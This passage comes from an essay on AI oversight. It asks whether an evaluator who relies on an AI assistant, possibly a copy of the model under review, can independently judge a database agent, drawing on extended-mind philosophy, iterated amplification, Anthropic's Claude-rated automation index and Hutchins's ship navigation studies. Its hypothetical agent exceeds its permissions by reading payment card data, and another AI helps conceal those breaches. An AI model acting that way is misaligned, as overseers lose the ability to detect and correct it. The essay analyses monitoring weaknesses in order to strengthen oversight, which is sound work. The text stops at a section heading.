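In ordinary talk, "the same AI" can mean at least three things. It can mean the same *weights*, the billions of numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds. It can mean the same *instance*, a single run of those weights on a particular conversation or task, or the same *family*, the models a developer releases under one name, such as Claude. If each of the 4,000 sessions is a separate run, the evaluator is reviewing 4,000 instances of what may be a single set of weights.

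*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) explains that counting machines, though simpler, works badly because people can move an AI system to other hardware or clone it, and the same hardware can run separate models. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI's character, sets out six framings of an AI self: the weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, and a model with its scaffolding.

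David Chalmers, who helped supply premise 2, has also given a reason to doubt premise 4. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), he argues that the things people talk to when they use a chatbot are at least quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. This is a weaker claim than that they have genuine minds. He thinks a quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to one thread of conversation and its memory, rather than the abstract model or the hardware instance that runs it. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, whose characters have one set of memories at work and another at home. On this view, the evaluator's exchange with her assistant and each of the agent's sessions are separate threads, so the assistant isn't the target even if both run on the same weights.

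Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticizes Chalmers for focusing on the mechanics of these exchanges and leaving out phenomenology, the question of what experience, if any, accompanies them. This is a fair criticism of a theory of minds, but it matters less to an evaluator, who mostly needs to know which process produced which text.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) defend a related view with a stricter condition. As *This Is So Claude!* summarises it, an instance has a kind of psychological continuity because the model carries information forward while it processes a text, and a change of model breaks that continuity even if the user's conversation goes on. This affects even the closest case on the list. Suppose the agent opened the payment table on the 3rd and the company upgraded the model on the 10th. If the evaluator reopens the session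 on the 12th and asks why the agent opened the table, a new model reads the old one's record and composes an explanation. The explanation may be good, but on this account the target isn't explaining itself.

Beckmann and Butlin also consider a *model-persona view*. A model can take on different characters, or personas, which researchers associate with regions of its internal activity. On this view, all instances of a model that occupy the same region belong to one mind. The assistant and the database agent could then be one mind without sharing a conversation, provided they run on the same model in the same persona. If training left a model with only one persona, there would be one mind per model, so the case for premise 4 grows stronger as developers get better at giving a model a single stable character. But if the agent had broken its permissions after slipping into an unusual persona,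 it would count as a different mind from the assistant in the sessions the evaluator cares about. Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence as preliminary and the question as unsettled.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but acknowledges that this is hard. One of its examples is an agent that starts as Claude 6.1 and over time receives new weights, different standing instructions and a new conversational context. The paper also notes that AI systems from different companies can work together seamlessly. If shared goals are what make one agent, an assistant from another developer that began helping the database agent hide its breaches might count as part of the target, although it comes fourth on the list above. The evaluator couldn't check this by inspecting the weights, because nobody can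 yet read beliefs and desires from them. She would have to infer the assistant's goals from its behaviour, and most of the behaviour she sees is its reports.

### Twins

An overseer's mind literally shares a part with the AI she is reviewing if she relies on that same instance, or on a component of it such as the vendor's built-in summariser, and if the tool meets the integration conditions. If her assistant is only another copy of the model, the argument that they overlap depends on counting the weights as the shared part.

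Suppose all instances running on the same weights count as one system. Premise 4 is now true of the copy, but premises 2 and 3 must also be about the weights, or the argument switches from instances to weights partway through. The evaluator, however, consults and trusts a particular instance with her logs loaded into it. A defender can reply that the weights are part of every instance, so a mind that includes the instance also includes the weights. But the same reasoning applies to everyone who relies on that model heavily enough to meet the integration conditions. The evaluator, the company's lawyer and a student in another country would all share a part of their minds, and nobody would conclude that the student can't form an independent opinion of the lawyer.

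It also isn't obvious that weights can be a shared part. They are a pattern, like the text of a novel, and different machines hold separate copies. Two instances on the same server may read from the same stored copy, and then they do have a physical part in common. But moving one of them to another data centre would end the sharing without making the evaluator's finding any more reliable.

Two instances of one model are like identical twins, who develop from the same genetic design and are alike in many ways but have no parts in common. If both twins learned the wrong date for a battle from the same teacher, and one marks the other's history exam, she will mark the wrong date as correct even though they are separate people.

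That worry is a case of error dependence, and it applies even when the assistant and the system under review are not literally the same. Copies of a model have had exactly the same training and differ only in the instructions and material they have received since. Different models from one developer probably share much of their training data and methods. Models from different developers have less in common, though most learned from much of the same public text.

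How much the similarity between reviewer and target matters also depends on why the target went wrong. Suppose the database agent read a column of card numbers because it was labelled "ref_4" and the agent didn't recognise what it held. A copy of the same model reading the log may well not recognise it either. Now suppose the agent knew what the column held and read it anyway because that was the quickest way to finish its job. A copy assigned to find breaches has no such reason to overlook this and may flag it at once. So a copy is a poor check on what the model doesn't know but may be a better check on what it does under pressure. The counting script would list every time the agent opened the payment table, whatever the reason, but it would miss card numbers stored anywhere else.

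### An overseer made partly of the target

One well-known proposal puts copies of the target into the overseer on purpose. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, were concerned with tasks too large for any person to judge, such as managing the security of a big computer network. Developers train a model by giving it examples of good work or by scoring what it does, and for such tasks nobody can supply either. Their method, *iterated amplification*, lets a human expert, H, use several copies of the model in training, X, as helpers. The expert and the helpers together, written Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X), do the teaching. Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

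1. H receives a question, perhaps about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. H picks out a smaller question and X answers it. They repeat this a fixed number of times, and then H answers the original question.
2. A second model, H′, learns from records of these exchanges to imitate H's choice of subquestions and H's final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and, with X's help, answers many more questions in the same way.
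4. X learns to give the answers that H′ and the helpers reached together.

At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone, and X learns to copy H's answers to simple questions. Once X can answer those, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones. H and X together stay modestly better than X alone, and X keeps learning from their joint answers.

Christiano and his co-authors tested this on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. Amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written algorithm played the part of the human throughout, and Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge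 that the experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

If a system is defined by its weights, an overseer made up of the human, H, and copies of the AI, X, includes the system under review, at least until the next training update makes those copies an earlier version of it. If each running instance is its own system, H's helpers are separate from the one under review. H's contribution matters more for oversight than this distinction. There is no outside measure of a good answer, so the only standard is how H divides the questions and combines the results. The process starts from questions H can answer unaided, so its foundation doesn't depend on X. On harder questions, H may see only small parts of the document and otherwise relies on X's subanswers. If every copy of X misreads the same kind of clause, H can easily build the misreading into the final answer,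 and X will then learn it as correct.

The human also tends to do less of the overseeing. H′ already produces the training answers, and the 2018 paper suggests that a sophisticated X might eventually choose the subquestions too.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) reports that many of the proposals use the amplification framework. In one of them, the model learns to imitate a human who has access to the model, and that human, with the model's help, also inspects the model whenever it changes. So by 2020 the amplified human had become an overseer in this report's sense as well as a teacher. The overview adds that the procedure doesn't always need an actual human.

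A similar arrangement now occurs outside training, as in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The investigators had more reason to be wary than H did in the 2018 experiments, where an algorithm that couldn't get bored or run out of time played H.

### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

Dario Amodei, one of the inventors of iterated amplification, now runs Anthropic, which makes Claude. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs, based on ratings by Claude models.

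The index uses the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3 the AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

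IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured how automated its internal AI R&D work is. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and compiled about 15,000 tasks. It grouped these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude judge assigned the automation levels.

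The judge and the workers were different instances of Claude, so whether they were the same system depends on the definition. Whether they shared weights depends on which versions did the work and which did the judging. Either way, they may make similar errors, and the judge had a lot of discretion. The published shares imply that roughly two-thirds of the work was rated AL3, one level below "leads". The difference between the two levels is between close direction and supervision, which are often hard to tell apart in a Slack thread. If the judge had moved an eighth of the AL3 work up a level, the headline figure would have been about 34% instead of 26%.

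Any bias could run in either direction. A Claude judge might credit Claude with decisions that a person made in an unrecorded conversation, or it might mistake routine human approval for close direction. A constant bias could not easily make a flat trend look like a rise from under 1% to 26%, so the increase is better supported than the percentages themselves. But that assumes the records stayed comparable. If Claude wrote more of the August records than the February ones, the judge may have been reading more of Claude's own accounts of its work and taking them at face value, as METR's analysis agents often did.

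According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic lists the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the challenges, along with the lack of standard methods. Avoiding AI altogether would have been hard, since people would have needed a long time to trace 15,000 tasks through the company's records. But they could have rated a random few hundred themselves and compared their ratings with the judge's, which would have tested the AL3 boundary directly.

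Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can monitor figures like these. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research but doesn't check the index. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that this had happened. An outside organisation doesn't share Claude's weights, but the company under review still limited the evidence that readers of the assessment could see.

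## Whether the overseer can become part of the AI system

According to the overlap argument, the assistant is part of the overseer's mind. That wouldn't make the overseer part of the AI system, because two things can share a part without either being part of the other, as two semi-detached houses share a wall.

The case that suits the overlap argument best is a database agent that comes with its own summariser, which the evaluator uses as her assistant. If the summariser also meets the integration conditions, the parts line up like this:

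her brain – her notes – **the summariser** – the database agent – the agent's tools

The evaluator's extended mind and the vendor's product share only the summariser. For her to be part of the product, it would also have to contain the rest of her extended mind, including her brain, and the overlap argument does not show that it does.

Smart's *Extended Cognition and the Internet* (2017) describes the same arrangement between two people, who both use their phones to get the Museum of Modern Art's address from the same online source. If that source can be part of a person's mind, it is part of both their minds. Smart calls these "conjoined minds" but doesn't suggest that either person has become part of the other.

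To get the overseer inside the target, someone has to show that her own thinking does some of the target's work.

### People as parts of a machine

Smart, a computer scientist, argues in *Human-Extended Machine Cognition* that the physical machinery behind a machine's cognitive processes may sometimes include human beings. This reverses the usual extended mind example, in which a person's thinking includes a tool, such as Otto's notebook.

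His main real-world example is a system that identifies birds in photographs. Few people can name an indigo bunting on sight, and the image software of the time was also unreliable at this. But almost anyone can say whether a bird has a blue belly or a cone-shaped beak. The software analyses the photograph, asks people online the question that would narrow down the species most, and uses their answers to choose the next question. If it is confident enough from the image alone, it identifies the bird without asking any questions.

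Smart sets three conditions for a case of this kind. The process must be one we would accept as cognitive, a mixture of people and technology must carry it out, and the technology must be the main source of control and coordination. The third condition determines whose process it is. Without it, the bird system could equally be a tool that extends the minds of the people who answer its questions.

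Smart argues that the people count as parts of the system because machines could replace them. In one example, a computer hands one step of a calculation to a person, who returns the same result as a backup processor would, in the same time. We would count the processor as part of the system, so Smart thinks we should count the person too. He makes the same point about Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers sorted images of galaxies by shape. If software took over the sorting, it would plainly be part of the system that sorts galaxies, and the volunteers were doing the same job.

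This shows that being human is no reason to exclude someone from the system, but it is less clear that it shows the person was part of the system. Suppose a company sends its accounts to an outside auditor, and later replaces him with an outside software service that gives the same opinions. The service isn't part of the company, so the swap gives us no reason to think the auditor was. The backup processor counts as part of the computer because it was inside the computer to begin with.

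Adams and Aizawa's objection about borrowed meaning is somewhat weaker as an argument against the evaluator becoming part of the AI system. Smart points out that if only some of a system's representations need a meaning of their own, the people in a hybrid system can supply it. A critic who uses the objection to argue that the assistant isn't part of the evaluator's mind may therefore be unable to use it to argue that she isn't part of the AI system.

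Some people whose job title is overseer meet Smart's conditions. Suppose the database agent must ask an employee for approval before it opens a payment record. The agent decides when to ask and how to word the request, and uses her answer to choose its next step, much as the bird software does with its volunteers. Unlike them, she can say no. But if she has approved every request for six months without reading any, a script that always returned "yes" would do her job just as well. She would then pass Smart's replacement test as a component of the agent, though a useless one, and she would no longer be overseeing it.

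### Where the centre is

Clark, by contrast, puts the living body, and the brain within it, at the centre of these hybrids, even when human thinking extends into the world. Smart quotes his 2008 statement that "Cognition is organism centered even when it is not organism bound." Clark compares a person and her tools to a spider and its web. The web may be part of how the spider catches flies, but the spider spins and maintains it. If a person were in the spider's position in every hybrid, an overseer could absorb her tools but no tool could absorb her.

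Smart thinks Clark's view is biased towards biology, and that Clark should keep the idea of a controlling agent but allow the agent to be a machine. The two views conflict less than they seem, since Clark's statement is about human thinking and Smart's thesis is about machines. It was reasonable for Clark to call the organism "currently the most active element" in 2008, but an assistant that reads 4,000 sessions while the evaluator reads 31 is more active than she is by most measures.

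In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) combined the two philosophies in an experiment. They built "Digital Andy", a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They split 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, into passages and stored them in an online database. When a user asks a question, a separate application finds the passages closest to it in meaning and sends them with the question, in one prompt, to a language model. In their tests, this was a version of GPT-3.5. Without the database, and with only a standard instruction to be helpful, the model didn't recognise Clark's term "wideware" and answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the name's Germanic origins. With the database, it answered both questions correctly.

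This looks like Otto and his notebook, so they asked whether the model and the database form an extended system. But the model already knew a good deal about Clark. When they only told it to impersonate him, it answered both questions correctly without the database. They don't think this settles the matter. Someone who could work out 777 × 999 in her head may still use pen and paper, and the paper plays the same part in her calculation as it would if she needed it. The question is whether the model uses the passages it receives, and its answers suggest that it does.

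The other difficulty, which they call the agency problem, led them to say no. Otto consults his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, but the model in Digital Andy never decides to consult anything. The application takes the question, searches the database, calls the model and collects the answer, so one could as easily say that the model is part of the application's extended processing as the reverse. They add in a footnote that the three of them disagree about how much this matters, and that the paper presents Smart's view. They also note that newer systems escape the problem because the model itself decides when to search or use a tool.

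One way to find the centre of a human-AI pair is to ask who starts the process and whom its results affect. By that test, an evaluator is the centre of her review, because it begins with her instruction and ends with her finding. An employee who approves payment records for an AI agent is not the centre of the agent's work, because the agent asks for her approval and then continues.

But starting a process takes very little work. METR's investigators started their analysis agents and wrote the final report, so they were at the centre by the test of who starts and finishes the process, even though the agents chose much of what the investigators read. Smart's earlier condition gives a less clear answer because it also depends on which parts direct the flow of information and, perhaps, which do most of the processing.

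The centre can also move from the evaluator to the assistant without much consequence. Suppose the evaluator's employer schedules the assistant to read new logs every night and to contact her only when it finds something suspicious. The assistant now calls her in, as the bird software calls in volunteers. She still reads only what it flags, so her finding is about as reliable as before.

This would not make her part of the target either. If the assistant recruits her, she becomes at most part of the *assistant's* processing. She is part of the database agent's processing only if the assistant is the agent or belongs to it, which is premise 4.

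The location of the centre matters more for blame. Smart thinks the technology in the bird system should get most of the credit or blame for the result. That seems harmless when someone misidentifies a bunting, but an evaluator who approved a bad agent could use the same excuse to blame her summariser, which her employer can't discipline.

### In the loop and on the loop

Baum and Laux ask what a person contributes to a decision process while a system is running, which avoids the question of where the person's mind ends and the AI begins. They use cause and effect to define "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", terms that people often use without a settled difference between them.

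- A *human in the loop* is necessary. Without her contribution, the process can't produce a decision at all.
- A *human on the loop* is an outside corrector. The process produces decisions by default without her, but she can step in to prevent, change or override a decision, or to change the process itself.

A person is in the loop if a computer carries out its suggestion only once she approves it. She is on the loop if the computer goes ahead unless she objects within, for example, thirty seconds. Baum and Laux think the person's role differs in kind between the two, and they compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. An older ten-level scale of automation places them side by side, at levels 5 and 6, as if the second only gave the machine a little more authority.

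An overseer on the loop may be doing her job even when she only watches, since she would have stopped a bad decision. But if a decision takes effect only after she approves it, she is in the loop, even if her approval has become routine.

The answer also depends on the process. A self-driving car may need its driver's permission to change lanes but choose its own route unless she objects, so she is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, but she may be able to set the brakes' sensitivity in advance. Baum and Laux therefore distinguish three kinds of correction on the loop: *synchronous*, while there is still time to change the decision; *asynchronous*, when someone reviews past decisions to improve later ones; and *anticipatory*, when someone sets the limits beforehand.

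The evaluator reviews a month of old logs, so she makes corrections after the fact. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied a similar job. Eight tutors on a university statistics course spent three months reviewing anonymised conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of this feedback before it affected students, so the feedback changed the assistant only once during the study. Better interface design didn't resolve the tutors' doubts about whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues describe the tutors as on the loop, which implies that they could intervene, but for most of the term they could describe the assistant's mistakes without being able to correct them.

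Baum and Laux define a *human overseer* as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor operations and intervene if necessary, to substantially reduce the AI's risks. They conclude that oversight is always a role on the loop, meaning that being an overseer does not make someone a necessary link in the ordinary chain of decisions.

This is why adding a person to the process may achieve little. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and on a natural reading, having a person click "approve" every time would be enough to avoid that restriction. But Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which that person doesn't provide.

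The conclusion is less secure for people who approve carefully. A well-trained employee who reads each request to open a payment record and refuses the bad ones seems to meet every part of the definition, although no record opens without her approval. Baum and Laux can reply that "intervene" means acting from outside the process, so she has two roles, approving requests and supervising the agent. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes their conclusion depend on how they use it as well as on what the definition lists.

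Being in the loop doesn't make anyone part of the AI system either. A judge who uses a computer's risk score to decide on parole is a necessary part of the decision, but she isn't part of the software. She and the software are both parts of the court's decision process. Her work would count as the software's own only if Smart's condition of machine control also held. Conversely, the people who answer questions about birds are parts of the machine on Smart's account, but they aren't in the loop under Baum and Laux's definition, because their answers are necessary for only some of the system's identifications.

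### Judging beside a system and judging through it

Two people with the same causal role may still think in different ways, so Baum and Laux add a second distinction. In a *complementary* arrangement, the person and the system form separate judgements and then combine them. In a *hybrid* one, the person's judgement depends on the system's representations or is partly made up of them. The two distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations.

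| | Complementary | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| **In the loop** | A judge weighs a risk score along with the law and the facts of the case | A surgeon operates through a display that marks types of tissue and zones of risk |
| **On the loop** | A safety operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard | A clinician corrects an early-warning system in intensive care |

The judge could decide on parole without the score. The surgeon's augmented-reality display overlays earlier scans, live sensor readings and an AI's tissue classifications on her view. It lets her see boundaries she couldn't see otherwise, and the operation can't go ahead unless she acts. The warehouse robots navigate and pick up goods by themselves, and the operator steps in when she judges, from her own understanding of the warehouse, that something is wrong.

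The intensive-care clinician works outside the system, but her judgement isn't wholly her own. The system monitors the patients and raises alerts without her. She can override its order of priority, adjust the alarm thresholds, or take a case to senior staff or the supplier when the system misses a pattern. Over many rounds of setting it up, using it and reviewing the results, she has absorbed its way of ranking danger. When she decides that it has ranked a patient too low and moves him up, she makes a correction that the system couldn't have made. Her judgement still depends on what she absorbed from it. Baum and Laux therefore locate the hybrid in her correction rather than in the alert, which the system produced alone.

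As an example they don't discuss, suppose the system uses heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen levels but has no measure of confusion. The clinician may often disagree with it about how serious a fall in blood pressure is, and she may usually be right, but she has stopped asking patients whether they know where they are. If the hospital judged her independence by counting her overrides, it would rate her as very independent and miss that she no longer checks for confusion.

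The clinician's case does not show that minds overlap with machines, though. She learned these patterns and would keep them if the hospital switched the system off. The system caused her to judge as she does, as a teacher might have, without becoming part of her. The surgeon is a better candidate for an extended mind, because she loses her view of the tissue when the display fails. Baum and Laux's definition covers both cases because it includes judgements that merely depend on a system's representations. Someone who rejects the extended mind can therefore accept everything they say about the clinician.

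The clinician also influences the system. Each time she changes a threshold, its later alerts reflect her decision. If she agrees with most of the alerts after a year of this, that is partly because her own decisions shaped them.

### The microscope

Baum and Laux propose a counterfactual test for telling complementary arrangements from hybrid ones. An arrangement is complementary if the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by independent means, and hybrid if she couldn't. They acknowledge that this is a matter of degree.

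The test's result depends largely on the phrase "in principle". The evaluator could in principle read all 4,000 sessions herself, and METR's investigators could have read their transcripts in about thirty years, so the test would class both cases as complementary, although they all depended heavily on their assistants. If we instead ask what someone could have done in the time available, almost every useful tool, including a search engine, makes its user's judgement hybrid.

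The test doesn't detect the problem that the overseer never opened 3,969 of the sessions. A defender can say that the test is about how someone reasons, and that an assistant that only finds information for her doesn't change her reasoning. That would explain why sorting the sessions under headings such as "debugging" could be a problem even if she read every one, but the unopened sessions are a problem too.

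The test also gives false alarms. A microbiologist who checks a hospital's water for bacteria needs a microscope to judge their shape and number. Her judgement is therefore hybrid by the test, yet nobody thinks the microscope compromises her oversight of the bacteria.

If the hospital instead asks her to find out whether the microscope distorts what it shows, her dependence on it matters a great deal, even though she uses it in the same way. Whether a hybrid judgement is a problem therefore depends on what she is judging, which the test leaves out. Baum and Laux come close to including it when they write that effective oversight needs some independence from "the system under scrutiny". In their intensive-care example, the system that shaped the clinician's judgement is also the one she oversees, so they don't need to distinguish the two. For an evaluator who uses an assistant, the system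 that shapes her judgement has to be distinguished from the one she oversees.

Adding the condition that the representations come from the target would not correctly identify the hybrid judgements that weaken oversight. It would include too many, because nearly all oversight uses material that the target produced. The evaluator couldn't judge the database agent without the logs of what it did, and a doctor can't judge a patient's pain without asking him about it. The condition would also leave some out. An assistant from another developer might fail to recognise the card numbers in the column "ref_4", just as the database agent did, and the evaluator would then miss the breach.

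A better addition is that a hybrid judgement weakens oversight when the representations behind it tend to go wrong in the same cases as the target, or when the target can make them go wrong. The microscope passes this test because the bacteria have no influence on its lenses. If they could coat a lens with a film that hid them, it would fail, even though the lens and the bacteria would still be separate things. The clinician's training fails because the system taught her to overlook the same patients it overlooks.

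With this addition, hybridity itself is no longer the problem, since the twins who learned the same wrong date were separate thinkers. Hybrid judgement is still a useful warning sign, because long practice with a system is one of the easiest ways to pick up its mistakes without noticing.

### One person with both jobs

Sometimes the person who runs a process is also the only person who could plausibly oversee it. The driver of a self-driving car chooses the destination, a choice the car can't make without her, and also supervises the driving. Baum and Laux say their definitions allow one person to hold both roles. The roles remain distinct, so she is still an overseer when she takes part in the process.

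An overseer who becomes part of the AI system is in a worse position to oversee it. Taking part keeps her engaged and familiar with the system, but it can take away the critical distance she needs. It also creates conflicts of interest and increases the risk of automation bias.

Baum and Laux recommend using outside benchmarks and dividing oversight into layers. One person would monitor individual decisions as they happen, another would look for patterns across many decisions, and a third would check that everyone followed the law and the organisation's rules.

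The evaluator has both jobs in relation to her assistant. She is in the loop because her review produces no finding until she signs it, and she is the only person who sees enough of the assistant's work to correct it. A colleague in the second layer might notice that the assistant has flagged fewer than one session in a hundred at every company she has reviewed, and question whether the companies really have so few breaches. He could test the assistant by planting twenty known breaches in the next set of logs and counting how many it finds. But if he has a hundred old reviews to read and asks the same assistant to summarise them, the summaries will probably describe its work favourably.

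## Checks inside a single thinking system

The colleague who reads the evaluator's old reviews is hardly an outsider, since he works for the same employer and may use the same assistant. On the distributed view of cognition, a researcher can treat all of them as one system in which the database agent produces logs, the assistant summarizes them, the evaluator turns the summary into a finding, and her colleague compares findings. If the whole system does the thinking, none of them is outside it, and its verdict on the database agent looks like a self-assessment.

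The best-known study of distributed cognition describes a system that constantly catches its own mistakes. That is good reason to doubt the assumption behind this worry, that a check has to come from outside the system it checks.

### How a ship finds its position

In 1984 Edwin Hutchins, a researcher at a US Navy laboratory, went to sea to study how individuals think at work. He writes in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that he did not realize how important it was that the crew shared the thinking until after his first study period aboard. He came to treat the whole navigation team as "a cognitive and computational system".

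Most of the time one person can keep track of a ship's position. When the ship enters or leaves port, the work can become too much for one, and a team takes over. It repeats this cycle:

1. Bearing observers sight landmarks through telescopic sights and read off the compass direction of each one as a three-digit number.
2. A recorder takes the numbers and passes them to the plotter.
3. The plotter turns each number back into a direction and draws it on the chart as a line through the landmark. The ship must be somewhere on that line.
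4. Two lines cross at a point, which is enough to fix the position, but the plotter always draws a third.
5. The plot goes to support the decisions of the conning officer, who is responsible for the ship's movements.

The third line is a check. In practice the three lines form a small triangle, which grows if one bearing is wrong. If an observer reads 107 as 117 for a landmark two nautical miles away, his line misses the ship by more than 600 metres, and the plotter can see at once that something is wrong.

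Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, found surprisingly high error rates aboard the ships they observed, but the teams detected and corrected "virtually all" of the errors themselves. Someone who saw only the final positions would not have suspected so many errors. The paper gives no count, and the researchers could record only mistakes that they or the crew noticed, so "virtually all" is an estimate. But they watched real operations on several ships, taped many of those operations, and could draw on Hutchins's knowledge of navigation to notice errors.

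On their account, catching an error requires access to the faulty step or some trace of it, enough knowledge to expect something else, attention to spare, and a perspective from which the fault is visible. Navy careers happened to supply the knowledge. Novices start with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and move up to plotting. Information takes the same route, so whoever receives a number has usually once had the job of producing it. In one case, at noon, with the ship already west of the harbour, a novice had to work out how much farther west it could go and still be back by 1600. He marked off four hours' sailing from the harbour entrance, and a more experienced sailor who was watching pointed out that a ship that went that far would not be back in time.

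An overseer who works with an AI assistant has a much weaker version of this advantage. She may have read logs herself before assistants took over, but evaluators who join later may never do so, and they will have less idea of where a summary is likely to go wrong. Having access to the material is also a poor substitute for reading it closely, as METR's investigators found with their analysis agents' reports.

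Perspective may be the most interesting of the four conditions, because the ships get it by giving people separate jobs. An observer can treat a bearing as just three digits, but the plotter has to think about where it points, so a number that would put the ship on dry land looks absurd only to the plotter. Seifert and Hutchins suggest giving the observers a display of the full compass circle, so that they think about directions too and catch their own errors. But they note that an observer who knows roughly what number to expect may be more likely to see that number, and they leave the choice to the system's designers.

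Some ships also have an officer called the evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and watches how the others do them. Because he is separate from the work, he often notices an error later than someone doing it would, and the team has one fewer person to do the work. But his job includes checking whether the result matches what is outside the window. He is still a member of the team and has the same charts and instruments. The others who catch errors are team members too, and belonging to the same system has not stopped them from catching errors.

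The team does have blind spots, because all three bearings depend on the same gyrocompass. If the compass is three degrees out, so is every bearing. Usually the three lines then form a wider triangle, which reveals the error. But if the ship and the three landmarks lie on one circle, the lines still meet at a single point, in the wrong place. On a circle with a radius of one nautical mile, the fix would be about 190 metres off with no visible sign of error. Evidence that doesn't depend on the compass, such as radar distances, can expose the mistake. In *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a thread on a sailors' forum, a contributor who saw this work on US Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987 says that a second team plotted the position by radar at the same time.

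### When the parts influence each other too much

Hutchins used computer simulations to test the common assumption that a group thinks better if its members communicate more. He published the simulations in a 1991 chapter, *The Social Organization of Distributed Cognition*, and again in his book.

Each member of the simulated group was a *constraint-satisfaction network*, a simple model of someone trying to make sense of a situation. Smart, Sycara and Richardson illustrate such networks in *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition Using a Computational Model* with a doctor deciding whether a sore throat is bacterial or viral. The network has a node for each possible belief, such as "bacterial", "viral", "fever" and "swollen lymph nodes". Positive links connect beliefs that support each other, and negative links connect beliefs that conflict. In their example, swollen lymph nodes support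 the bacterial diagnosis, a fever counts against it, and the two diagnoses exclude each other. Activation spreads along the links until it settles into a pattern, which is the network's interpretation. Because the links work in both directions, a network that already leans towards "bacterial" also reduces the activation of its "fever" node, and later evidence of a fever has to overcome this. So even a single network shows *confirmation bias*, the tendency to discount evidence against one's first interpretation.

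Hutchins connected several networks and varied how they influenced one another. Networks that did not communicate could easily reach different interpretations if they differed in their links, the evidence they received or their starting activation. Networks that communicated from the outset came under pressure to find a shared interpretation, and the group usually showed more extreme confirmation bias than isolated networks did. He also restarted the same group repeatedly, each time raising its "persuasiveness", the strength of the networks' influence on each other. According to his description, reproduced in the blog post *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), the networks moved quickly "in groups to the available interpretations", some to one and some to another, and then responded only a little to new evidence.

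Strong connections could also produce two camps instead of unanimity, neither of which considered the evidence much. An employer therefore can't infer from disagreement among its reviewers that any of them is still paying attention to the logs.

Hutchins also considered a group so richly connected that it amounts to a single "megamind", an idea he found in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He expected it to be more prone to confirmation bias than any individual. Asked whether real people could ever communicate richly enough for that, he answered "Perhaps". His closest human evidence is a 1982 study by Buckhout, in which groups of witnesses wrote joint descriptions of a suspect. These were more complete than individual descriptions but contained significantly more false details.

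In *Collective Cognition*, Smart, Huynh and colleagues describe later simulations by Glinton and colleagues that represent trust as a number. Each agent assigns a probability to some fact being true. Once that probability passes a threshold, such as 80%, the agent adopts the belief and tells its neighbours. Only some agents have sensors, and the sensors are sometimes wrong. Suppose an agent is 70% sure and a neighbour reports that the fact is true. If the agent assumes its neighbours are right 60% of the time, Bayes's rule raises its probability to about 78%, which is below the threshold. If it assumes they are right 85% of the time, its probability rises to about 93%, so it adopts the belief and passes it on.

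When agents trust each other very little, beliefs hardly spread. When they trust each other very strongly, one neighbour can change an agent's mind, and large chains of conversion are frequent. In between, most changes stay local, but occasionally one more sensor reading converts the whole group. In such a chain, each agent counts its neighbour's report as new evidence, although the neighbour may only be repeating what it heard.

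Parachuri and colleagues then added simulated humans, whom the other agents trusted more and who updated their beliefs less often. A few of them helped beliefs spread, but a larger share held the spread back. The extra trust was an assumption of the model, but it is plausible for organisations. If the evaluator signs what her assistant told her, her superiors receive the finding with a person's credibility behind it, although the only evidence for it is the assistant's.

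None of this predicts how a particular group of people and AI systems will behave. Hutchins's networks could not ask each other for reasons, and persuasiveness in an office is not a setting that someone can adjust. But it does suggest that the distributed version of the worry is right in one respect, which is that a system can become so tightly connected that its parts no longer check one another. AI systems that exchange complete working records could get closer to that than people who only talk.

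### A delusion with two participants

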